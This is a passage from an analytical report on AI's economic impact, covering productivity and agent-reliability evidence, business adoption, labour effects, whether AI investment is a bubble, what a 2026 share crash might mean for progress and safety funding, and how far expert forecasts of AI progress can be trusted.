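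How much AI helps also depends on the worker. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, cites earlier research in which less skilled support staff gained most from an AI assistant. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions (small units of code) in the programming language Python in the United States and had raised programmers' output by 3.6 per cent, but found that the benefits went to experienced programmers. A support assistant can pass on what good colleagues already know, but using a coding tool well requires spotting its mistakes.

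Scientists describe a similar bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output. The hours saved are weak evidence because nobody timed the work and the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. The bottleneck is more believable because it matches the programming records.

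### Why a capable agent can be unreliable

People have to check AI's work because a long job gives it many chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. Its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50 per cent |
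|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 14 steps |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 69 steps |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 693 steps |

The last column is the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of the reliability per step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small improvements in reliability can matter a great deal. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes little difference on a short test but makes jobs ten times as long feasible. An agent could therefore disappoint for years and then become useful quite suddenly.

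Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, partly because they can correct themselves. If an agent makes errors on 1 per cent of steps but repairs four in five of those errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.2 per cent per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 82 per cent. Errors also tend to cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that do long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

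METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how dependable a model would be at work. If a model had a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent success, and its success rate fell with task length in the same way as GPT-5's, its horizon would be about seven hours at 80 per cent success and about eight minutes at 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure extrapolates far beyond what METR's tests can support, and newer models may follow a different curve. Still, a model that can often do a week's work may be dependable only on very short tasks, and many businesses need dependability.

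*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains how Narayanan's team found that reliability was lagging behind accuracy. It separates reliability into consistency (getting the same result each time), robustness (coping with small changes), predictability (knowing when it may be wrong) and safety (failing without serious harm). The paper scores consistency by running each task several times, working out its success rate p and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that fails at random 30 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.16.

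The study covered 15 models on just two benchmarks, and stronger models have come out since. But the slow growth in reliability helps explain why companies with impressive demonstrations struggle to hand the work over to agents. Giving staff more time to get used to the tools won't fix this unreliability, so the finding supports the view that sellers have overstated what agents can do unsupervised.

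Testing AI on whole freelance projects is more realistic than testing it on isolated steps. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare AI's work with a paid professional's, and that the score is the share of projects on which AI's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder, the best score rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months. The best agent's work therefore still fell short of the professional's on about 200 of the 240 projects.

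The score is still low, so someone who wants to replace freelancers today will mostly be disappointed, but a sixfold improvement in eight months is not what we would expect from a stalled technology. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects come with clear instructions and are fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

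### The 95 per cent claim and business adoption

In August 2025 newspapers reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. NANDA's researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences. They reported that 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had successfully put one into use.

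The 95 per cent therefore includes the 80 per cent of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better. 50 per cent of organisations piloted one and 40 per cent put one into use, or four in five of those that ran a pilot.

The definition of success is also weak. NANDA counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives described a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. It did not audit accounts, and a company may benefit from a tool without being able to trace the benefit to its profits. The organisations weren't a random sample. A failure rate of 75 per cent for specialised tools would still be disappointing, but it could mean that the tools were poor or that companies hadn't yet learned to fit them into their work. The famous number can't show which, so planners are wrong to quote it as proof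 that AI doesn't work.

NANDA also found that employees at more than 90 per cent of the companies used personal AI tools for work, though only 40 per cent of companies had bought an official subscription. Individuals can adopt AI long before their employers do, so adoption by firms is a poor guide to how many people use it. Personal use also creates a security problem, because a company's security staff can't protect data in tools they don't know about.

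AI agents are at an earlier stage. Gartner reported in October 2026 that 17 per cent of organisations had deployed them and more than 60 per cent expected to within two years. It did not describe its sample, and plans are usually more optimistic than results. In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. Cancellations would be consistent with overstated capabilities if the agents couldn't do the job, but they are also a normal part of finding out where a new technology is useful.

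Official surveys have larger and more representative samples. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's figure was a little under 10 per cent in the autumn of 2025. The bureau then broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The figure was close to 18 per cent around the start of 2026, though most of that jump probably came from the change in wording.

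Adoption keeps rising in these surveys, which fits diffusion better than a fad. But the surveys count a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI. They also usually give a small firm as much weight as a very large one. They can't show how much work AI does or how well.

People can change their habits quickly when they don't need an organisation's permission. Programmers used to post their questions on the website Stack Overflow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the site received 986 new questions a month, 99.1 per cent fewer than in 2022. The decline had begun years before ChatGPT, but AI now offers programmers a free and immediate alternative.

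Companies' buying habits have changed much less. Malo and colleagues examined whether firms were using AI to build software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, 32 per cent of respondents reported that their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase and built with AI instead. Yet purchased software's share of American investment had grown. A company that builds a tool must also test, maintain and secure it, and a subscription covers much of that work. If more companies switch, individual purchasing decisions will change well before national investment totals do.

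### Why productivity statistics may lag

Electricity took a similarly long time to affect productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the historian Paul David, showed that electricity provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving machines in American factories around 1900, and only a little over half by about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster, and David attributed about half of the acceleration in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors. The delay came from the slow redesign of factories that Narayanan describes.

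*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers a theory of this pattern. When a company adopts a general-purpose technology, it also invests in training, new ways of working and better data. Statisticians count the wages and materials used, but they mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, so its path resembles a J.

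An example makes the accounting clearer:

1. A company has 100 workers, who each produce one unit a day. Output is 100 and measured productivity is 1.
2. It moves five workers to redesigning its operations around AI. The other 95 produce 95 units, so measured productivity falls to 0.95, although the five are building something valuable.
3. The redesign raises each worker's output by 15 per cent, and the five return to production. Output rises to 115 and measured productivity to 1.15.

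Between the second and third steps, measured productivity rises by 21 per cent, though the redesign improved each worker's output by only 15 per cent. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting this hidden investment for computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017.

The theory is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI doesn't work. But companies selling a disappointing product can also use it as an excuse, because in its early years a failed investment looks the same as one that is slow to pay off. To tell them apart, economists need to follow the companies that adopted AI first and see whether their output eventually rises. The software firm that He and colleagues studied is encouraging, but it is one company in the industry where AI works best.

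### A low estimate and the first signs of growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks:

1. AI could do or help with about 20 per cent of tasks.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
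3. Costs on those tasks would fall by about 14.4 per cent on average.
4. Total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, would therefore rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 per cent over ten years.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53 per cent, because early studies of AI had looked mainly at tasks that are easy to learn.

AI has improved so much since 2024 that Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. If companies used AI for half of the tasks it could do, and saved twice as much on each as he assumed, the productivity gain would be about 2.9 per cent over ten years, which is still only about 0.3 per cent a year. For a much larger gain, AI would have to take on many more kinds of task, make new products possible or speed up science, and his calculation mostly leaves these out. His estimate is therefore a reasonable guide if AI makes some existing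 work cheaper, but not if it does most research.

The first possible signs of a larger effect appeared in early 2026. In the *Financial Times* that February, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its average pace over the previous decade. He argued that the economy was entering the rising part of the J-curve.

One year of strong productivity growth is not enough to show that AI is raising productivity. Statisticians revise output and employment figures, and productivity growth can easily change by a percentage point from one year to the next. Productivity also rises when companies hire cautiously while sales hold up, whether or not they use AI. The national figures are compatible with AI adding 0.3 points a year, which economists couldn't distinguish from normal variation, or all of the extra 1.3 points, which would be about 20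 times the annual effect that Acemoglu predicted.

### Are jobs disappearing?

The clearest evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, though they did not find widespread job losses. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment has not discernibly fallen.

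Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Fewer young Canadians were getting jobs, even in occupations with little exposure to AI. A weak economy usually hurts new workers first, because companies can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. The American and French comparisons between occupations help separate AI's effect from a general slowdown, but they can't rule out a separate slump in the exposed occupations, such as the one that followed the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom.

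A larger American estimate has the same problem. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

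The timing suggests that AI wasn't the main cause at first. White-collar employment began falling five months after the release of ChatGPT, and in March 2024 the best systems still succeeded only half the time on tasks that take a programmer about four minutes. AI could have contributed more since then. The estimate also depends on the old trend continuing without AI, and no one knows whether it would have.

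Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The true number may be higher, because companies don't have to give a reason for cuts, or lower, because a company can impress investors by blaming AI for cuts caused by falling sales.

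Falling employment also doesn't prove that AI can do the work. A manager who believes exaggerated claims about AI may stop hiring graduates, find a year later that the tools aren't good enough, and start hiring again. The graduates will still have lost a year of pay and experience. Governments therefore have reason to prepare help for young workers even if they think AI is overhyped.

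## Is AI investment a bubble, and what would a crash change?

Investors have paid for much larger gains than most workplaces have seen so far. Nobody can be sure yet whether this is a bubble, but we can estimate how much AI would have to earn to justify the investment. Investors have become much less confident that it will earn that much, and AI share prices have fallen steeply since October 2026.

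### How much companies are spending, and whose money it is

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree…* (2026). The four companies' plans total up to about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

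Some estimates are larger because they include more companies or more types of spending. Gartner (2026) expects all AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure this year. Its $2.59 trillion forecast covers all AI spending worldwide, of which infrastructure is the largest part.

By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had also committed to spend more than $3 trillion in later years, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

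At first the big technology companies paid for AI mainly out of their profits. In 2026 they began to borrow heavily, and Alphabet sold a 100-year bond. Alphabet and Meta now spend more than their operations bring in. In August, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a partnership with Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Gartner's *Why New Models for AI Infrastructure Financing Matter to CIOs* (2026) covers the partnership. The move to debt makes a crash more dangerous because companies can cut spending that comes from profits whenever they like, but they have to make debt payments on time. If they can't, the losses spread to banks, insurers and pension funds.

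Revenue is growing fast but is still small beside these sums. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million and has committed to about $895 billion of spending, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

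Nvidia, by contrast, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its sales were about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Many other companies also buy its chips, but the comparison shows that most of the money so far has gone to AI infrastructure suppliers.

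### What the investment has to earn

On 14 October, Gartner estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12 per cent return on investment. Gartner expects them to receive $3.6 trillion at most, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

If companies keep spending at this pace, Gartner thinks more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by then. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) explains that an asset is impaired when it can no longer earn back its cost, and that its owner must then reduce its value in the accounts. The machines keep working after this write-down.

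Gartner's test is harsh. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects companies to invest $7.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030, which is less than the test's $8.5 trillion. The test therefore seems to require nearly all the equipment to pay for itself by 2030, including chips installed that year. But a data centre that opens in late 2030 will earn most of its money after that year.

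A gentler test spreads the cost of equipment over the years in which it is useful, like the payments on a loan:

A = C × r / [1 − (1 + r)^−N]

Here C is the cost, N is the useful life in years, r is the annual return that lenders and investors require (which rises with interest rates) and A is the revenue needed each year. At a 12 per cent return, $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years has to bring in $277 billion a year.

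Gartner's statement gives no chip lifetime or interest rate, so the following calculation tries several:

1. Suppose companies invest $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026, and then $1.2, $1.4, $1.6 and $1.8 trillion in the four years to 2030. This adds up to $7.5 trillion.
2. Each year's equipment starts earning the year after its owner buys it.
3. Add up the revenue that owners need by the end of 2030.

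| Useful life | 8 per cent return | 12 per cent return | 16 per cent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.9 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $5.6 trillion |
| 4 years | $4.2 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $5.0 trillion |
| 5 years | $3.6 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| 6 years | $3.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

On this test, Gartner's forecast of $3.6 trillion would be just enough if equipment lasted six years and investors accepted a 12 per cent return. But electricity, staff and repairs cost extra, and longer-lasting equipment mostly lets owners earn the required money later. Under the same assumptions, they would need another $1.8 trillion in 2031 alone, half of what Gartner expects them to receive in all the years to 2030.

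The lifetime of the chips matters more than interest rates. Cutting it from five years to four raises the required earnings as much as increasing the return from 12 to nearly 18 per cent. Chips usually become uncompetitive before they break. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, as Genewein and colleagues report, the rent on an old chip should fall by about a third a year, so owners have to earn most of their money early. At a 12 per cent return, $1 trillion of equipment with a five-year life would need to earn about $490 billion in its first year.

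Owners can earn income from old chips for longer while computing power is scarce. A crash would reduce demand and so shorten the chips' useful life, just when their owners most needed the income.

### The case for a bubble

People who see a bubble point to circular deals as well as the size of the gap. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to run Nvidia's chips in new data centres. OpenAI also has deals with Oracle and with AMD, another chipmaker. Oracle is to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing, and OpenAI can become a large shareholder in AMD.

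Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker can report $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in a growing company, but nobody outside the two firms has paid for anything. If the AI company later finds enough customers, the investment will have been a sensible way to finance a good client. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both the value of its stake and a major buyer. Telecommunications suppliers made similar arrangements in the 1990s, and many of their customers went bankrupt.

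CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is the usual example of the danger from debt. It is one of the "neoclouds", companies that specialise in this business and have no older, profitable one to fall back on. Ma (2026) reports in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* that CoreWeave's shares fell sharply in October and the price of insurance against its default surged. The price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years also reached a record, about $2.61 a year for every $100. Gartner expects more than 80 per cent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Its analyst Will Sommer thinks most providers of AI computing won't recover their investments before the current generation of chips is replaced, according to Gibson (2026) in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*.

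Official bodies have been worried about AI investment since at least October 2025, when the Bank of England warned of a sharp correction if investors lost faith in AI, and Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared the market with the dot-com boom. In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned that falling asset prices could cause large losses on loans made outside ordinary banks. By the Federal Reserve's October meeting, nearly all its officials were concerned about AI debt and "complex and opaque financing structures".

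The STAR 50, a Shanghai index with many chip and technology companies, lost about 40 per cent between July and late October. Reuters and the *Financial Times* both described the fall as the bursting of China's AI bubble.

American shares followed. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November, and the company lost more than $2.5 trillion in value, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. Its shares reached $115.10 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second. That week the Nasdaq, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell 10 per cent in its worst week since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). A rally the following Monday lasted one day, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes*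 (2026), and on 4 December Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years.

### The reply

The best argument against a bubble is that the main suppliers are making a lot of money. Most of the failed internet companies of 2000 had few customers and no profits. Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year and raised its forecast for 2027 in the week its shares plunged. When he chaired the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell said that AI companies, unlike many dot-coms, have real earnings.

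Customers also want more computing power than companies can supply. Google's cloud revenue rose 82 per cent in a year, and Alphabet's finance chief said demand "still outpaces" the company's investment, CFO Dive reports. Alphabet's shares fell about 7 per cent anyway, because it had raised its spending plans again.

Neither argument settles the matter. Nvidia's profits come from customers who still have to earn back what they spent. The circular deals make it hard to know how much of the demand comes from people who use AI and how much from companies spending investors' money. There is also now some doubt about Nvidia's accounts. Bomey cites a Reuters report that American regulators are investigating its accounting practices, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the 4 December fall in its shares to a report that it would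 file its quarterly accounts late.

People have also announced the end of the boom many times. Ma lists the alarms, including DeepSeek's release of a cheap Chinese model in early 2025, the admission by OpenAI's chief executive that there was an AI bubble, and the collapse of South Korean shares this summer. Each time, American shares recovered and reached new records. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, used language models trained on *The Economist*'s articles since 1843 to estimate when the newspaper's coverage pointed to a bubble. The estimated probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 was about 97 per cent. However, past bubble signals implied an average 20 per cent chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7 per cent of the time.

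False alarms show that bubbles are hard to time, but they don't rule one out. Ma wrote in October, weeks before the worst falls, that investors' persistence could itself be a sign of a bubble.

Whether prices were justified depends mostly on future growth, which nobody can predict. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third, and those two figures are consistent with very different projections. If revenue keeps growing 47 per cent a quarter, it will reach about $318 billion a year by the third quarter of 2027, and the required sums will start to look possible. If each quarter's growth rate is instead a third of the one before, as it was in the third quarter, revenue will level off at around $84 billion a year.

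Part of the investment is probably a bubble. The clearest cases are the neoclouds and the chips that companies buy late in the boom and on credit. The evidence is weaker for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which have profits from other businesses and can wait longer for a return.

### What earlier crashes left behind

After the railway and dot-com crashes, people went on using both technologies more and more.

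| | British railways | Internet and telecommunications | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in prices | About two-thirds, 1845 to 1850 | 78 per cent on the Nasdaq, March 2000 to October 2002 | 47.5 per cent for Nvidia, October to November 2026 |
| Use afterwards | Passenger journeys roughly doubled in the 1850s | Users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to 1 billion in 2005 | Too early to tell |
| Life of the assets | Many decades | Decades for cables | A few years for chips, decades for buildings |

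The assets survived because bankruptcy changes who owns a railway or a cable without destroying it. A new owner who buys a $100 million cable for $10 million can charge much less and still make a profit. In the 2000s, cheap cable capacity helped companies offer video and other services that would have cost too much before the crash.

AI may follow the same pattern, but the assets left over from the boom will help it less. Fibre-optic cable that nobody needed in 2001 was still useful in 2008, whereas an AI chip that sits idle for three years will compete with new ones that offer about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, if chips keep improving at their recent pace. Buildings, power connections and trained engineers will keep more of their value. So will the models, because a company can copy and run them for as long as it has suitable chips.

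The AI boom is also larger relative to the economy than the railroad and internet booms were. The Wall Street Journal estimated in September 2026 that AI investment was 3.6 per cent of American output, compared with 2.2 per cent for the railroads in the 1800s and 1.1 per cent for the internet build-out between 1996 and 2003. Halving AI investment would remove spending worth 1.8 per cent of output, though part of that loss would fall on the countries that make the chips. A crash could therefore cause a recession regardless of how well AI works.

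### What a crash would show about capability

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can fall for many reasons while AI keeps improving. NPR attributes November's fall to higher interest rates, turmoil in Nvidia's leadership and the midterm election victory of the Democrats, who had promised tougher regulation and slower construction of data centres. None of these affects what AI can do, and METR's new measurements that month showed that it was still improving fast.

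Progress in AI can reduce profits because competition between good models pushes prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters.

OpenAI's recent trouble looks more like evidence of a slowdown. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) connects the reported stall in revenue growth with a poorly received model. But GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models that lead Epoch AI's capability index. Customers may have been disappointed because they expected more, because a rival suited them better, or because the tests don't measure what they care about. Only the last would be a reason to doubt the measured progress.

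A crash should still change people's estimates a little, because a real stall in capability would make one more likely. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that AI will stall within two years. The planner also thinks that a crash would be 80 per cent likely if AI stalled and 40 per cent likely if it didn't. After a crash, the chance of a stall becomes:

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4) = 0.26

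So the estimate rises from 15 to 26 per cent. These inputs are invented, but any planner who thinks crashes often have other causes will get a similarly modest change. The size of the change also depends on why the crash happened. If AI companies cancelled large training runs because the latest ones had produced hardly any improvement, that would be strong evidence of a plateau, but cancellations because lenders wanted their money back would be almost no evidence about the technology's limits.

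### How a crash could slow progress

Even a crash with purely financial causes could slow AI down, because developers need money for computing power. A simple calculation suggests how much.

If the computing power that companies buy grows 2.5-fold each year, the latest year's purchases make up 60 per cent of the computing power they own. Suppose they own 100 units, 60 of which they bought in the past year. Suppose also that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing next year and that companies keep their old chips.

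| Spending on chips next year | Units added | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the recent pace | 150 | 250 |
| Stays level | 90 | 190 |
| Falls by half | 45 | 145 |

If spending halved, AI computing power would grow much more slowly, but the world would still have 45 per cent more of it a year later. The slowdown might also go unnoticed for a long time, since companies often finish data centres that are already half built, as the railway companies did with their lines.

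The largest training runs would probably be cut back more than the total. A company short of money has reason to give its chips to paying customers before its researchers. It might train smaller models, run fewer experiments and release new systems less often. Fewer experiments would also mean fewer discoveries about how to use computing power well, so the effects could last for some time after spending recovered.

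A crash would hurt some AI companies more than others. Gartner expects large cloud companies to be able to fund AI investment from their other income for years. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. At its third-quarter rate of spending, that would cover about two years of operating costs with no revenue, but much less of its long-term commitments. A crash could even help a developer with cash. Anthropic said it pays significantly more for computing power on short contracts than under its long-term deals. The short-contract price would fall if struggling competitors gave up their chips.

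A crash would therefore most likely slow progress and leave fewer companies developing AI. The size of the slowdown can only be guessed, because neither the AI winters nor the dot-com crash hit a technology that was improving this quickly or that could do part of its own research.

### What a crash would do to safety work

AI safety work depends partly on the boom for its funding, because people at AI companies are among its most likely donors. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of charges in the third quarter for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Much of this money will go to other causes. A donor with Anthropic shares who budgeted using the highest price on the first day of trading would have had 23 per cent less to give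 by the end of the second day.

A crash has cut off AI safety grants before. The FTX Future Fund, which drew its money from the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, became a major funder of AI safety in 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had promised. Donors' exposure is also documented. The present fall in AI shares will probably cut off grants too if it lasts, though this is conjecture.

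It is more speculative to say that a crash would lead AI companies to cut their safety teams. A company trying to save money may protect the staff who bring in revenue, and much safety research brings in none. Commercial pressure can leave safety teams short of resources even in good times. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, but it dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. But companies can't easily sell AI to banks and hospitals without testing it, so some kinds of safety work would survive a crash.

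The failure of many AI suppliers is so far only a forecast. Gartner warns companies that build on AI to prepare for discontinued models and unstable prices, even if they own no infrastructure. A hospital whose supplier closed might have to switch models quickly, without repeating the checks it had made on the old one. A bankrupt developer's models and customer records could also be sold to repay its creditors. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it sold its customers' genetic data along with the rest of the business. Nobody knows how a bankruptcy court would treat a powerful AI model, or whether the developer's security staff would stay long enough to protect it.

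With surplus computing power, university safety researchers could afford experiments that only large companies can run today, but so could criminals and developers with no safety policy. Cheap surplus chips did appear after the cryptocurrency crash of 2022, when people sold off the graphics cards they had used to mine digital coins. A glut of AI chips is still speculative. In October 2026, buyers were competing for scarce capacity and its price was rising.

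Politicians might lose interest in AI if its share prices collapsed, but that is also conjecture. They might conclude that the danger had been part of the sales pitch, or turn to unemployment and failing banks. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. During the November falls, Democrats preparing to take control of Congress were promising stricter rules for AI, and voters had just backed local bans on new data centres. But regulation that follows a crash tends to deal with whatever caused the losses. After the dot-com crash and the accounting scandals that came with it, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts and audits. A similar law after an AI crash might protect investors without doing anything about dangerous models.

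## How far can forecasts of AI progress be trusted?

Share prices are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do, so many planners turn to people who forecast it directly. These forecasters survey AI researchers, pool the guesses of skilled amateurs, model the computing power that human-level AI might need, or extend trends in test results. Sarma and colleagues collected their main estimates and found that they had moved much earlier:

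| Method | Event | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | AGI, by the site's own test | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra's computing-power model | AI that transforms the economy | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer data) |

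### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median from a year before. Yet the median date for full automation of labour, when machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, was 2116.

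Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because companies also have to deploy the technology. But Grace and colleagues told people answering either question to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

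The most likely explanation for the conflict is the wording of the questions. People asked about tasks could picture AI in general. The question about labour came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which would have led people to think about the hardest cases. Suppose someone considers the ten hardest jobs and gives machines a 93 per cent chance of mastering each by 2047, independently of the others. The chance that machines master all ten is then 0.93^10, or about 48 per cent. Someone who doesn't consider the jobs one by one may be much more confident. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers.

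Nobody knows which wording gives the better forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that even changes of wording within one definition can move the predicted date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as forecasts shifted between 2022 and 2023. The date a survey predicts is therefore weak evidence on its own. It is more useful to track how answers to an identical question change, because the effect of the wording should mostly cancel out.

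### What the 2026 panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing group about AI roughly once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, and 58 "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. More than 1,000 members of the public also took part.

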